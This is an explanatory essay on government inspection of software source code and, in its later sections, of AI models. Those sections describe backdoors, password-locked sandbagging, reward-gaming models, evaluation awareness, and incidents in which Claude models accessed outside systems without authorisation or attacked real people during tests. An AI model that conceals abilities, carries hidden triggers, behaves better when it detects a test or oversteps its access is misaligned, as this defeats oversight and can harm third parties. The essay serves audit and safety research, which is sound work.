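Russia often requires a source code review before a Western company can sell security software there. The reviews are for the FSB, Russia's security service, or for FSTEC, a defence agency that counters cyber-espionage. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) counted 13 Western products that FSTEC reviewed between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the three years before the article. Russia said it was looking for backdoors, which was a reasonable concern after Snowden's disclosures. American officials suspected it was also looking for flaws to exploit.

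One of the products was ArcSight, which collects records of activity from across a network and alerts analysts to signs of an attack. The Pentagon used it to guard, among other things, the network on which it exchanges classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that Echelon, a Moscow testing company with close ties to the Russian military, had reviewed ArcSight's source code in 2016. Former ArcSight employees feared that a flaw in the code could let an attacker keep the software from alerting the Pentagon to a break-in. The Pentagon could not easily switch to another product. Its logistics agency had written that ArcSight was so deeply embedded that the agency could not consider competitors without overhauling its systems.

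Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which then owned ArcSight, said its code was "in no way compromised". The reviewers had worked under close supervision at an HPE research centre outside Russia, and no code had left the building. Other vendors described similar precautions. SAP, the German software company, banned recording devices and pencils from its review rooms, and Cisco checked its code for exploitable vulnerabilities before letting anyone see it.

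Most of these precautions protect trade secrets better than they protect customers. Nobody can memorise a million lines of code, but a reviewer who finds a password written into the login code, such as "copperkettle", can remember it without notes and could use it against customers. Cisco's precaution differs because it removes flaws before the reviewers arrive, though it can remove only the flaws that Cisco finds.

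What happened to the flaws Echelon found therefore matters more than what happened to the code. Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC said the reports went into a government database of security threats. The developer would have known about a flaw before the government did, but neither Markov nor FSTEC said how long before, and customers also need time to install a repair. HPE said the reviewers had found no backdoors in ArcSight, but would not give further details. In a 2014 paper, Echelon's directors said they had found vulnerabilities in half the software they reviewed.

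Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018) found that Russia had reviewed ArcSight and products from SAP, Symantec and McAfee, and that at least a dozen federal agencies used software from one or more of the four vendors. The Pentagon told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that such reviews could help Russia and China find flaws in the software.

#### Was anyone harmed?

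None of the officials, experts or companies that Reuters interviewed could name an attack that a Russian review had made possible. This is only weak evidence that no such attack happened, because a spy agency would try to hide how it had learned of a flaw. Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that hackers would still have to get past firewalls and other defences before they could use a flaw in ArcSight.

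Spy agencies can also steal source code. In 2014 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the American National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network and copied some of its source code. In 2020 hackers read some of Microsoft's source code, and the US government later linked them to Russian intelligence. Microsoft played down the danger, saying it did not rely on the secrecy of its code to keep its products secure. Both break-ins suggest that source code is useful to spies, but that refusing an inspection may not keep it from them.

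Britain's inspection of Huawei carried the same risk for other countries. GCHQ breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting British ones, and it directed the inspectors at HCSEC, who found hundreds of flaws in equipment that operators used all over the world. HCSEC normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as it told the government, which limited any advantage GCHQ could gain. No public evidence shows that GCHQ used HCSEC's findings to break into foreign computers, but an operator in another country would have to trust that it hadn't, as the Pentagon would with Echelon.

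#### The vendors that stopped

Symantec ended the reviews in early 2016 because it had decided that one of the Russian laboratories was not independent enough of the government. Its chief executive, Greg Clark, later said that the company would refuse such reviews to any foreign government, according to Interaksyon's *Source code reviews pose unacceptable risk* (2017). He had seen no "smoking gun" linking a review to an attack, but thought the risk to customers outweighed the sales. He admitted that the decision was easier for Symantec than for some competitors because it sold relatively little in Russia. Without the reviews, Symantec could no longer get approval for some of its business products there.

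Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017) reported that McAfee had also stopped letting foreign governments review its source code. Micro Focus, the British company that bought ArcSight in 2017, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve each one. These decisions could not undo earlier reviews. Russia had reviewed Symantec's antivirus software in 2012, and the Pentagon and the FBI were still using the product in 2018, although Symantec had updated it many times.

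### The American disclosure law

HPE had not told the Pentagon agency that maintains the military's networks about the ArcSight review, and nothing in military contracts required it to. In August 2018 Congress passed a law to change this, section 1655 of the annual defence act. The law prohibits the Pentagon from using information technology, cybersecurity products, industrial control systems or weapon systems unless the vendor discloses:

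- whether it has let any foreign government review the code of a non-commercial product that it developed for the Pentagon, or has an obligation to do so
- whether it has let certain governments, which the Pentagon lists as cybersecurity risks, review the source code of any product the Pentagon uses or plans to use, or has an obligation to do so
- whether it has held or sought an export licence for products containing code written specially for the Pentagon's non-commercial systems

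The first two questions cover reviews since 12 August 2013, so the ArcSight review would count but Symantec's 2012 review would not. The law exempts open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

The Pentagon can still buy a product after a disclosure. If the Secretary of Defense decides that a review has created a national security risk, the Secretary must take steps to reduce it and may attach conditions to the purchase. This seems sensible, because banning every product that Russia had reviewed could have left the Pentagon without ArcSight and with no replacement ready.

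The Pentagon did not propose the contract rules needed to carry out the law until November 2024, "over six years after Congress enacted the requirement", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule* (2024). It does not appear to have issued a final version. Paperwork can hardly explain the delay, since the Pentagon estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that each response would take half an hour. The draft is broader than the law. It covers reviews of commercial products by any foreign government or person, so a vendor would have to report a British review as well as a Russian one.

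### What China could see at Microsoft

China has had access to Microsoft's source code since 2003, when its Information Technology Security Evaluation Center joined the company's programme for governments. Recorded Future, a security company, concluded in 2017 that the centre was an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. According to Fortune (2017), Microsoft said it had cooperated for two years with a Chinese security review of Windows.

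In *Microsoft in China*, the consultancy Horizon Advisory judges it "very likely" that reading Microsoft's source code has helped Chinese intelligence break into computers, including the US government's. That is plausible, but the consultancy infers it from China's access to the code and does not identify an attack that depended on that access.

The evidence of harm is stronger for Microsoft's early warnings about software flaws. Microsoft tells security firms in its Active Protections Program about flaws shortly before it releases the repairs, so they can prepare defences for their customers. About a dozen Chinese firms belong to the program, according to Windows Central. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a serious Windows flaw leaked.

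Microsoft suspected another leak in 2025. It warned members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Hackers then attacked SharePoint servers around the world, and Microsoft blamed some of the attacks on groups linked to the Chinese state. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that some experts thought a rogue member was the most likely explanation. China denied involvement in the attacks.

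The timing is suspicious, but attackers could have learned about the flaws in other ways. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and others could have investigated the same part of the program. ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though Microsoft said an engineer in the United States supervised them. Microsoft would not discuss the state of its own investigation, so the leak remains unconfirmed.

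In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending some Chinese members "proof of concept" code, which shows how to exploit a flaw. They now get a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the change applies in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China has required this since 2021 and gives companies two days to report. A Chinese security firm could therefore have passed Microsoft's warnings to the state while obeying Chinese law.

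The change did not affect the source code programme. A proof of concept is more useful to an attacker than source code because it shows where the flaw is and how to use it, while a government reading Windows code has to find a flaw among many millions of lines. An inspector's list of findings is similarly dangerous, and much easier to steal than the code.

### Publishing flaws without arming criminals

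California's researchers had to tell voters and county officials what was wrong with the voting machines without giving anyone instructions for rigging an election, so they split their reports into public and confidential parts. The public part explained what an attacker could achieve and which design mistakes made it possible. The confidential part held details that would help someone repeat the attack, such as the file names and line numbers in the Sequoia report. For the altered login check, researchers might disclose publicly that a hidden password opens every account, but would put the password "copperkettle" and the line where it appears in the confidential part.

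The split was particularly important because the machines stayed in use. A software company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within weeks, and researchers commonly wait for the repair before they publish. But California's vendors needed new certification for any repair, and some of the equipment kept its approval for another twelve years. The state also protected the work itself, and its Secretary of State published separate security plans for the code readers, the red teams and the document reviewers, along with a statement by Wagner on protecting sensitive information.

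HCSEC likewise gave its technical findings only to the operators, the government and Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board's public report was more general, but in 2019 it still gave a lot of detail, such as the 70 copies of OpenSSL in one base station. The Board said it needed the detail to justify giving only limited assurance, and to help operators that were not on the Board understand their risks. HCSEC evaluated products for five operators that year, but only two had representatives on the Board.

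An attacker who read in a public report that Huawei's software contained old copies of OpenSSL would have known to try OpenSSL's published flaws first. But the report did not say which programs contained them or how to reach those programs from outside, and the attacker could have found the copies by examining the binary. The detail helped the public much more than it helped attackers, because without it nobody outside the arrangement could have judged whether the Board's criticism of Huawei was fair.

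Neither California's confidential reports nor HCSEC's are known to have leaked, even though dozens of people handled the California material and HCSEC's findings circulated for more than a decade. Nobody appears to have linked an attack to the published versions either. A state that obtained the confidential reports would probably keep quiet, so only a careless leak would be likely to become public. Even so, this record suggests that inspectors can publish useful reports and still keep the most dangerous details secret.

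### Trade agreements that limit demands for code

Demands like Russia's also worried trade negotiators, who saw them as a way to force companies to hand over their technology. Two large trade agreements restrict such demands. The CPTPP, a pact among countries around the Pacific, took effect in 2018, and Britain joined it in 2024. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) took effect in 2020.

| | CPTPP | USMCA |
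|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Source code | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it |
| Software the rule protects | Mass-market software, but not software used for critical infrastructure | Any software |
| Access for regulators and courts | No specific exception | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
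| Government purchases | Exempt | Exempt |

Both rules protect only companies from other member countries, so a government can still demand code from its own companies. Both agreements also contain a general exception for national security. The agreements would not have stopped Britain from inspecting Huawei's code, since China belongs to neither and telephone networks are critical infrastructure. Russia is not a member either, so the rules could not have prevented the reviews that worried the Pentagon.

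The USMCA's exception for regulators clearly lets a Canadian regulator demand the code of an American product that it suspects of breaking the law. It is less clear whether Canada could require every American vendor to submit its code before its product goes on sale. The word "inspection" in the exception suggests that it could, but the word "specific" suggests that the regulator needs a particular reason.

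The United States had promoted these rules for years, and had proposed a similar one in talks at the World Trade Organization. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support. It said that governments were still debating how to regulate data and source code, and it did not want a trade rule to limit their choices. Supporters of the withdrawal wanted regulators to be able, for example, to check algorithms for discrimination. Business groups objected, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, called the withdrawal a win for China. In July 2024 most of the WTO negotiators settled on a text that contained no rule on source code.

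The withdrawal did not affect the USMCA, and the second Trump administration has returned to the older policy. In an agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business.

Negotiators wrote the CPTPP and USMCA rules with ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to AI. A government could argue that a model's weights are not source code, because no programmer writes them. A company could reply that the weights express an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as a series of steps for solving a problem. But the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, so the government seems to have the better argument.

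### Why stolen weights are worth more than stolen code

Someone who stole the code of Huawei's base station would still need Huawei's hardware, its build tools and engineers who understood the product. Even Huawei had trouble building the same binary twice. But someone who steals an AI model's weights has almost the whole product, because the software for running models is free and the thief can rent the chips. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot correct or withdraw the stolen copy.

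Model weights have already leaked from people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither leak came from a government inspection, and neither developer was trying to guard the weights as closely as a company would guard its best unreleased model. Both developers had also handed over copies, which an inspection does not require.

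### Inspecting a model on the developer's premises

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the computers. It recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and restrict the connections through which anyone uses the model. Inspection adds both people and connections, so a safe inspection would have to let inspectors study the weights without being able to copy them.

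One way to do this is to keep the weights on the developer's computers, have the inspectors run their tests there, and let only the results out. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection out of the secure system would make them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, but would need more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. An inspector could still receive several pages of text every second at the slower speed. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut the copying time to about a year and a half.

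Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way. It also required two people to authorise access to the weights. It aimed these protections mainly at criminals and other attackers without a government's resources, but an inspector might work for a foreign intelligence agency. An inspector who can touch the machines could also remove a drive, so the developer would need guards and searches as well as a slow connection.

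A slow connection doesn't protect a short secret. The design of a model, or a trick that makes training cheaper, might fit on one page, and a competitor could save months by learning it. SAP banned pencils to protect this kind of secret, but an expert can remember a page. A phrase that gets a model to ignore its safety training is even shorter. Like California's researchers, inspectors who find one could publish that the safeguards fail and give the phrase only to the developer.

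The developer and the inspectors would also have to agree on who checks the test results before they are released. Without a check, an inspector could hide pieces of the model's weights among the scores. But if the developer does the checking, it learns what the inspectors are looking for and could hold back results it dislikes. The protected hardware in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype partly solves this, because it can run an agreed test and release only the agreed scores. It works better for a test that the inspectors have written in advance than for an investigation in which each result suggests the next question.

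## What does inspecting an AI model require beyond reading its code?

The core of the program that runs a language model is short enough to read in an afternoon. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
x = numbers_for(text)
for layer in layers:
    x = x + layer.attention(x)
    x = x + layer.feed_forward(x)
next_word = pick(scores(x))
```

The program converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the model's layers, picks a likely next word and starts again. Inside `attention` and `feed_forward`, it multiplies the numbers by billions of weights, which it loads from a separate file. An inspector could not learn from these lines of code whether the model will give honest advice, flatter the user or explain how to make a weapon, because that depends on the weights.

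For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model to have hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The same program can run the original and all 56 versions, so reading its code would not help anyone tell them apart. If someone trained a model to obey any user who typed "copperkettle", that word would not have to appear in the code or the file of weights.

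### The parts open to inspection

An AI product has several parts besides the program that runs it:

| Part | What inspectors could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Which kinds of answers the developer rewarded | What the model actually learned |
| Training data | Whether the data included harmful or planted material | Which material affected the model's behaviour |
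| Weights | How the model responds to any test they choose to run | What the individual numbers mean |
| System instructions | What the developer tells the model before each conversation | Whether the model follows them |
| Safety filters | Which requests and answers separate software blocks | How the model would behave without them |
| Developer's records | Past test results, incidents and how staff responded | Whatever the staff missed or did not write down |

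Inspecting only a model's weights, or only a product built on it, can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An inspector who had only the weights could not tell which product they came from. One who tested only Fable would be testing the model and its safeguards together, and would not know how dangerous the model could be if someone got around the safeguards.

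A developer's records can reveal events that no test of the finished model would uncover. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. While gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff had found more transcripts with internet access that the company's earlier search had missed. METR's request for records was therefore useful even before METR had read any of them.

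### What white-box access adds

Most outside evaluators have worked with black-box access, or something close to it. The argument that this is not enough comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With white-box access, an inspector can also:

- record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text
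- change the activations and see how the answer changes, which researchers call steering
- train the model further and see what abilities or behaviours emerge

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recommends giving evaluators all of these, along with the model's raw reasoning (the text it writes before answering) and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from this access, but the paper also gives experimental evidence that the access matters.

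*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests have the advantages of working on any kind of model and showing how the system actually behaves. An inspector who sees a model give dangerous instructions can report the problem without explaining the model's activations. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

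Evaluators' access varies. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR could send the model requests and read its reasoning for ten business days (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. For a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR had much more internal information.

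### Games with a known answer

Nobody knows whether HCSEC missed any backdoors in Huawei's code, because nobody knows whether there were any. Auditing games avoid this problem because one group gives a model a hidden behaviour, another group looks for it, and the organisers compare the findings with the behaviour that was planted.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly, even when those answers were worse for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

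This result supports giving inspectors deeper access, but it does not show which kind of access they need. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and they might have succeeded with the data alone. Only one team had black-box access, so the difference could also have come from skill or luck.

#### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, organised a harder game about sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if its model could help someone make a weapon, and the model could avoid those safeguards by doing badly on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is the reverse of the altered login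 check, because the password reveals the model's normal ability instead of unlocking something forbidden.

The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them quirks, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators. Including harmless models let the organisers count false alarms as well as missed harmful models.

The investigators, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the activations, but they could not train the models. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. That left one correct classification out of five, when tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 on average.

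In the second phase the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

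A government may care less about that distinction than the investigators did. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, it can train the model on an example and measure the result, though this test is much less useful for finding out whether the developer concealed that ability.

The game involved few models and one team of investigators, so its scores are not reliable estimates of how often inspectors would fail. Taylor and colleagues also warn that restoring the abilities of models with passwords may be easier than restoring those of a model that had started to sandbag on its own.

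#### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

AuditBench was large enough to compare many tools. Its 56 models had 14 different behaviours, and the researchers had trained them not to confess when asked. The investigator was itself an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025 as a small, cheap model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right:

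| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also dictate the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Also steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box. With each tool, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. Their success seems to contradict the result of Anthropic's game, in which the black-box team failed. But these tools need more control over the model's input than an ordinary customer may have, since a commercial chatbot usually adds its own formatting to whatever the user types. A government with only a customer's account might therefore be unable to use the most successful tools in the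 study.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers also used two methods to discourage confessions, one more effective than the other. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. An inspector of a commercial model would not know which combination the model resembled.

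These success rates are generous, because an inspector who made ten accusations against a real company, only one of them correct, would not have a convincing report. AuditBench also contained no harmless models, so it did not measure the false accusations that caused so much trouble in UK AISI's game. But a more capable investigator might have used the tools better. In two-thirds of the attempts in which Haiku could have the model continue raw text without a second model's help, Haiku never did so.

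### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better tools might have found everything hidden in these games. But Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check:

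1. The attacker creates a secret key and adds a signature check to the model.
2. To use the backdoor, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature.
3. The model recognises the signature and gives the answer the attacker wants.

Someone testing the model from outside would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor, and with a modern signature that would take far longer than guessing a trigger word like "copperkettle". An inspector with white-box access might notice the signature check even without being able to activate the backdoor.

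The second construction remains hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature learning, a family of methods in which the computer first draws a large set of random numbers and uses them to take measurements of each input. Training then sets only how much importance each measurement gets. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but draws the random numbers from a subtly rigged distribution. The rigged numbers look random to everyone except those who know the secret behind the rigging, who can alter an input to change the model's answer.

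The proof applies only if its cryptographic assumptions hold, which most experts expect but nobody has proved, and if the attacker controls the random numbers. The result with white-box access covers only particular learning methods, which are much simpler than those behind today's language models. An inspector could block this specific attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the developer used them, much as California used a public draw to order its reviews. But that check could require repeating the training, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

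Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to backdoors planted through training data. Suppose an attacker cannot touch the weights or the random numbers, and can only slip in training examples labelled to teach the model a secret trigger. If the model can learn the trigger from 1,000 examples, an inspector with 1,000 similar examples can train another model to recognise it. If the trigger is too complicated for the inspector's model to learn, the attacker's model will not learn it either. Consistent with this theory, Kaneko's experiments with four language models found that the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

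This is reassuring about outsiders who contaminate a developer's data, although the inspector still has to obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps from a red team or after an attack. Kaneko's result does not apply to a dishonest developer, because the developer controls the weights and the random numbers.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that source code inspectors rarely faced. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

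Ordinary software can also be written to cheat in tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected laboratory conditions, and California's red team wrote voting-machine software that counted correctly in test mode. But in both cases somebody had to write instructions for recognising the test, which a reader of the code could in principle find. HCSEC also did much of its work on source code and binaries that were not running, and so could not respond to being observed. In a language model, evaluation awareness can develop without anyone programming it, from the model's general skill at working out what kind of situation a text describes. There may therefore be no separate part for an inspector to find or remove.

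By late 2026, AI models commonly considered whether they were being evaluated. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model did so in 96 per cent of the runs (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI, 2026).

Anthropic used a stricter measure. An AI investigator examined the model's activations during the company's automated safety tests, and a second AI judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a definite choice. It had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models. The two measures are compatible, because a model can suspect a test without acting on it. However, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much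 to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

#### How much difference does it make?

To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the results are good evidence that awareness of the test caused some of the better behaviour. An evaluator with black-box access could not have done the experiment, since it required editing the model's reasoning.

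A smaller experiment suggests that the effect can vary between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but hardly changed the older Fable 5.1's, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. But if the pattern is general, a government that told both models it was testing them could conclude that the newer one was much safer than it was.

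A model can also wrongly conclude that real targets are simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

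### Reading a model's internal computations

If a model may be tailoring its answers to the inspection, inspectors have a reason to look at its activations. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, resembles reverse engineering a compiled program. However, reverse engineers try to recover logic that a programmer wrote down, and nobody wrote down a model's logic.

A probe is one of the simplest tools. Researchers collect activations from examples of honest and deceptive answers, fit a formula that separates the two groups, and can then apply it to new answers. A sparse autoencoder is a more ambitious tool that breaks the activations down into thousands of features. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents, such as a language, a topic or a tone.

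These tools have detected things that a model did not put into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview remark on being tested in 0.8 per cent of test cases, but found signs of that awareness in 6.5 per cent when it used tools to read the model's activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, certain kinds of bad behaviour became somewhat more common. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, probes correctly detected deception in one model across many tasks and were much more effective than reading its answers.

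But the red team misled the probes with double negatives, which set off false alarms in harmless models, and the investigators could not tell which warnings to trust. The organisers of an auditing game know the truth and can check a tool against it. Nobody knows how often a commercial model is really aware of a test, so figures like Anthropic's 6.5 per cent depend on tools that cannot be checked in this way.

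AuditBench's results were also mixed. One of its models gave answers sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. Using chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when a sparse autoencoder pointed it to features about AI policy and criticism of government, and in 15 when it dictated the opening words of the model's answers, which requires no access to activations. On the models with the more effective training against confession, the investigator on average did slightly worse with white-box tools than with no extra tool. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

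Sometimes the investigator failed even though the tool worked. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming competitions, which was an excellent clue, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Inspectors of Huawei's source code faced a similar difficulty, since a scanner's warning is useful only to someone who knows what to look for next.

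Models with artificial behaviours may also be too easy to inspect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which might be missing if a fault developed gradually during ordinary training. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts for UK AISI and called white-box methods a promising backstop. They reported that companies were starting to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods were not mature enough for most safety-critical decisions. For now, a government could reasonably use interpretability to decide where to look more closely, but it should not approve a model on the grounds that the tools found nothing.

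### AI as the inspector

AI has also changed what inspectors can do with ordinary source code. In the August 2025 final of a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, the entrants' automated systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. Blaze and colleagues had considered finding half the flaws a very good result for reading by hand. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, and its maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe.

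Newer models are better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, a recent predecessor, on security tests that included Firefox and a collection of open-source programs. The public version, Fable 5.1, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, though its filters block many other requests about hacking.

Reading source code has become much cheaper. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. If an average line of code is about ten tokens, the model could read all 800,000 lines of Sequoia's system for about $64, whereas one person would have needed four years. A serious inspection would involve many readings, and the model's reasoning and reports would add to the cost. But even a thousand readings would cost $64,000, about a quarter of what California expected to spend on each system. One reading of TikTok's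 two billion lines would cost about $160,000.

HCSEC's inspectors could now plausibly have a model read every version of every product that Huawei sold in Britain. With a similar model, California's reviewers would not have had to choose which sections to examine, but they would still have had to wait for Sequoia to deliver its code. People would also have to confirm the flaws, decide which ones mattered and get the vendor to repair them. Huawei was already struggling to correct the underlying causes of the problems that forty people found.

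Deliberate backdoors remain harder to find. DARPA's organisers planted flaws and left them unchanged, but a dishonest vendor can run the same public models on its code before the inspectors arrive and rewrite a backdoor until none of the models detects it. Inspectors could make this more difficult by using models or methods that the vendor does not have, unless the transparency centre requires them to use the vendor's own tools.

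AI can also read far more of a developer's records than people can. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review them. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. But Anthropic's earlier AI search had missed a whole group of relevant transcripts, so inspectors would need to test such a search by hiding some known incidents among the records.

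In that search, a company used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* raises a similar concern about testing, because developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A model with a hidden objective could in theory sabotage the test, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler passed its hidden code on to the next compiler. Wheeler addressed that problem by using an unrelated compiler, and inspectors could likewise use a model from a different developer. That would help only if the second model did not share the first one's faults, and the two may well have been trained on much of the same text.

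## What powers do governments have to inspect AI systems?

An inspector who wants to study a model's weights needs either the developer's permission or the legal authority to demand them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials demand a model's weights and fine a company that refuses. American states require developers to publish or report certain documents, while federal officials mostly get access to models by agreement. Britain also relies on agreement.

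### The EU's power over models

The AI Act separates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from systems built for a particular use, such as ranking job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate one if the company has not supplied enough information to check whether it is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

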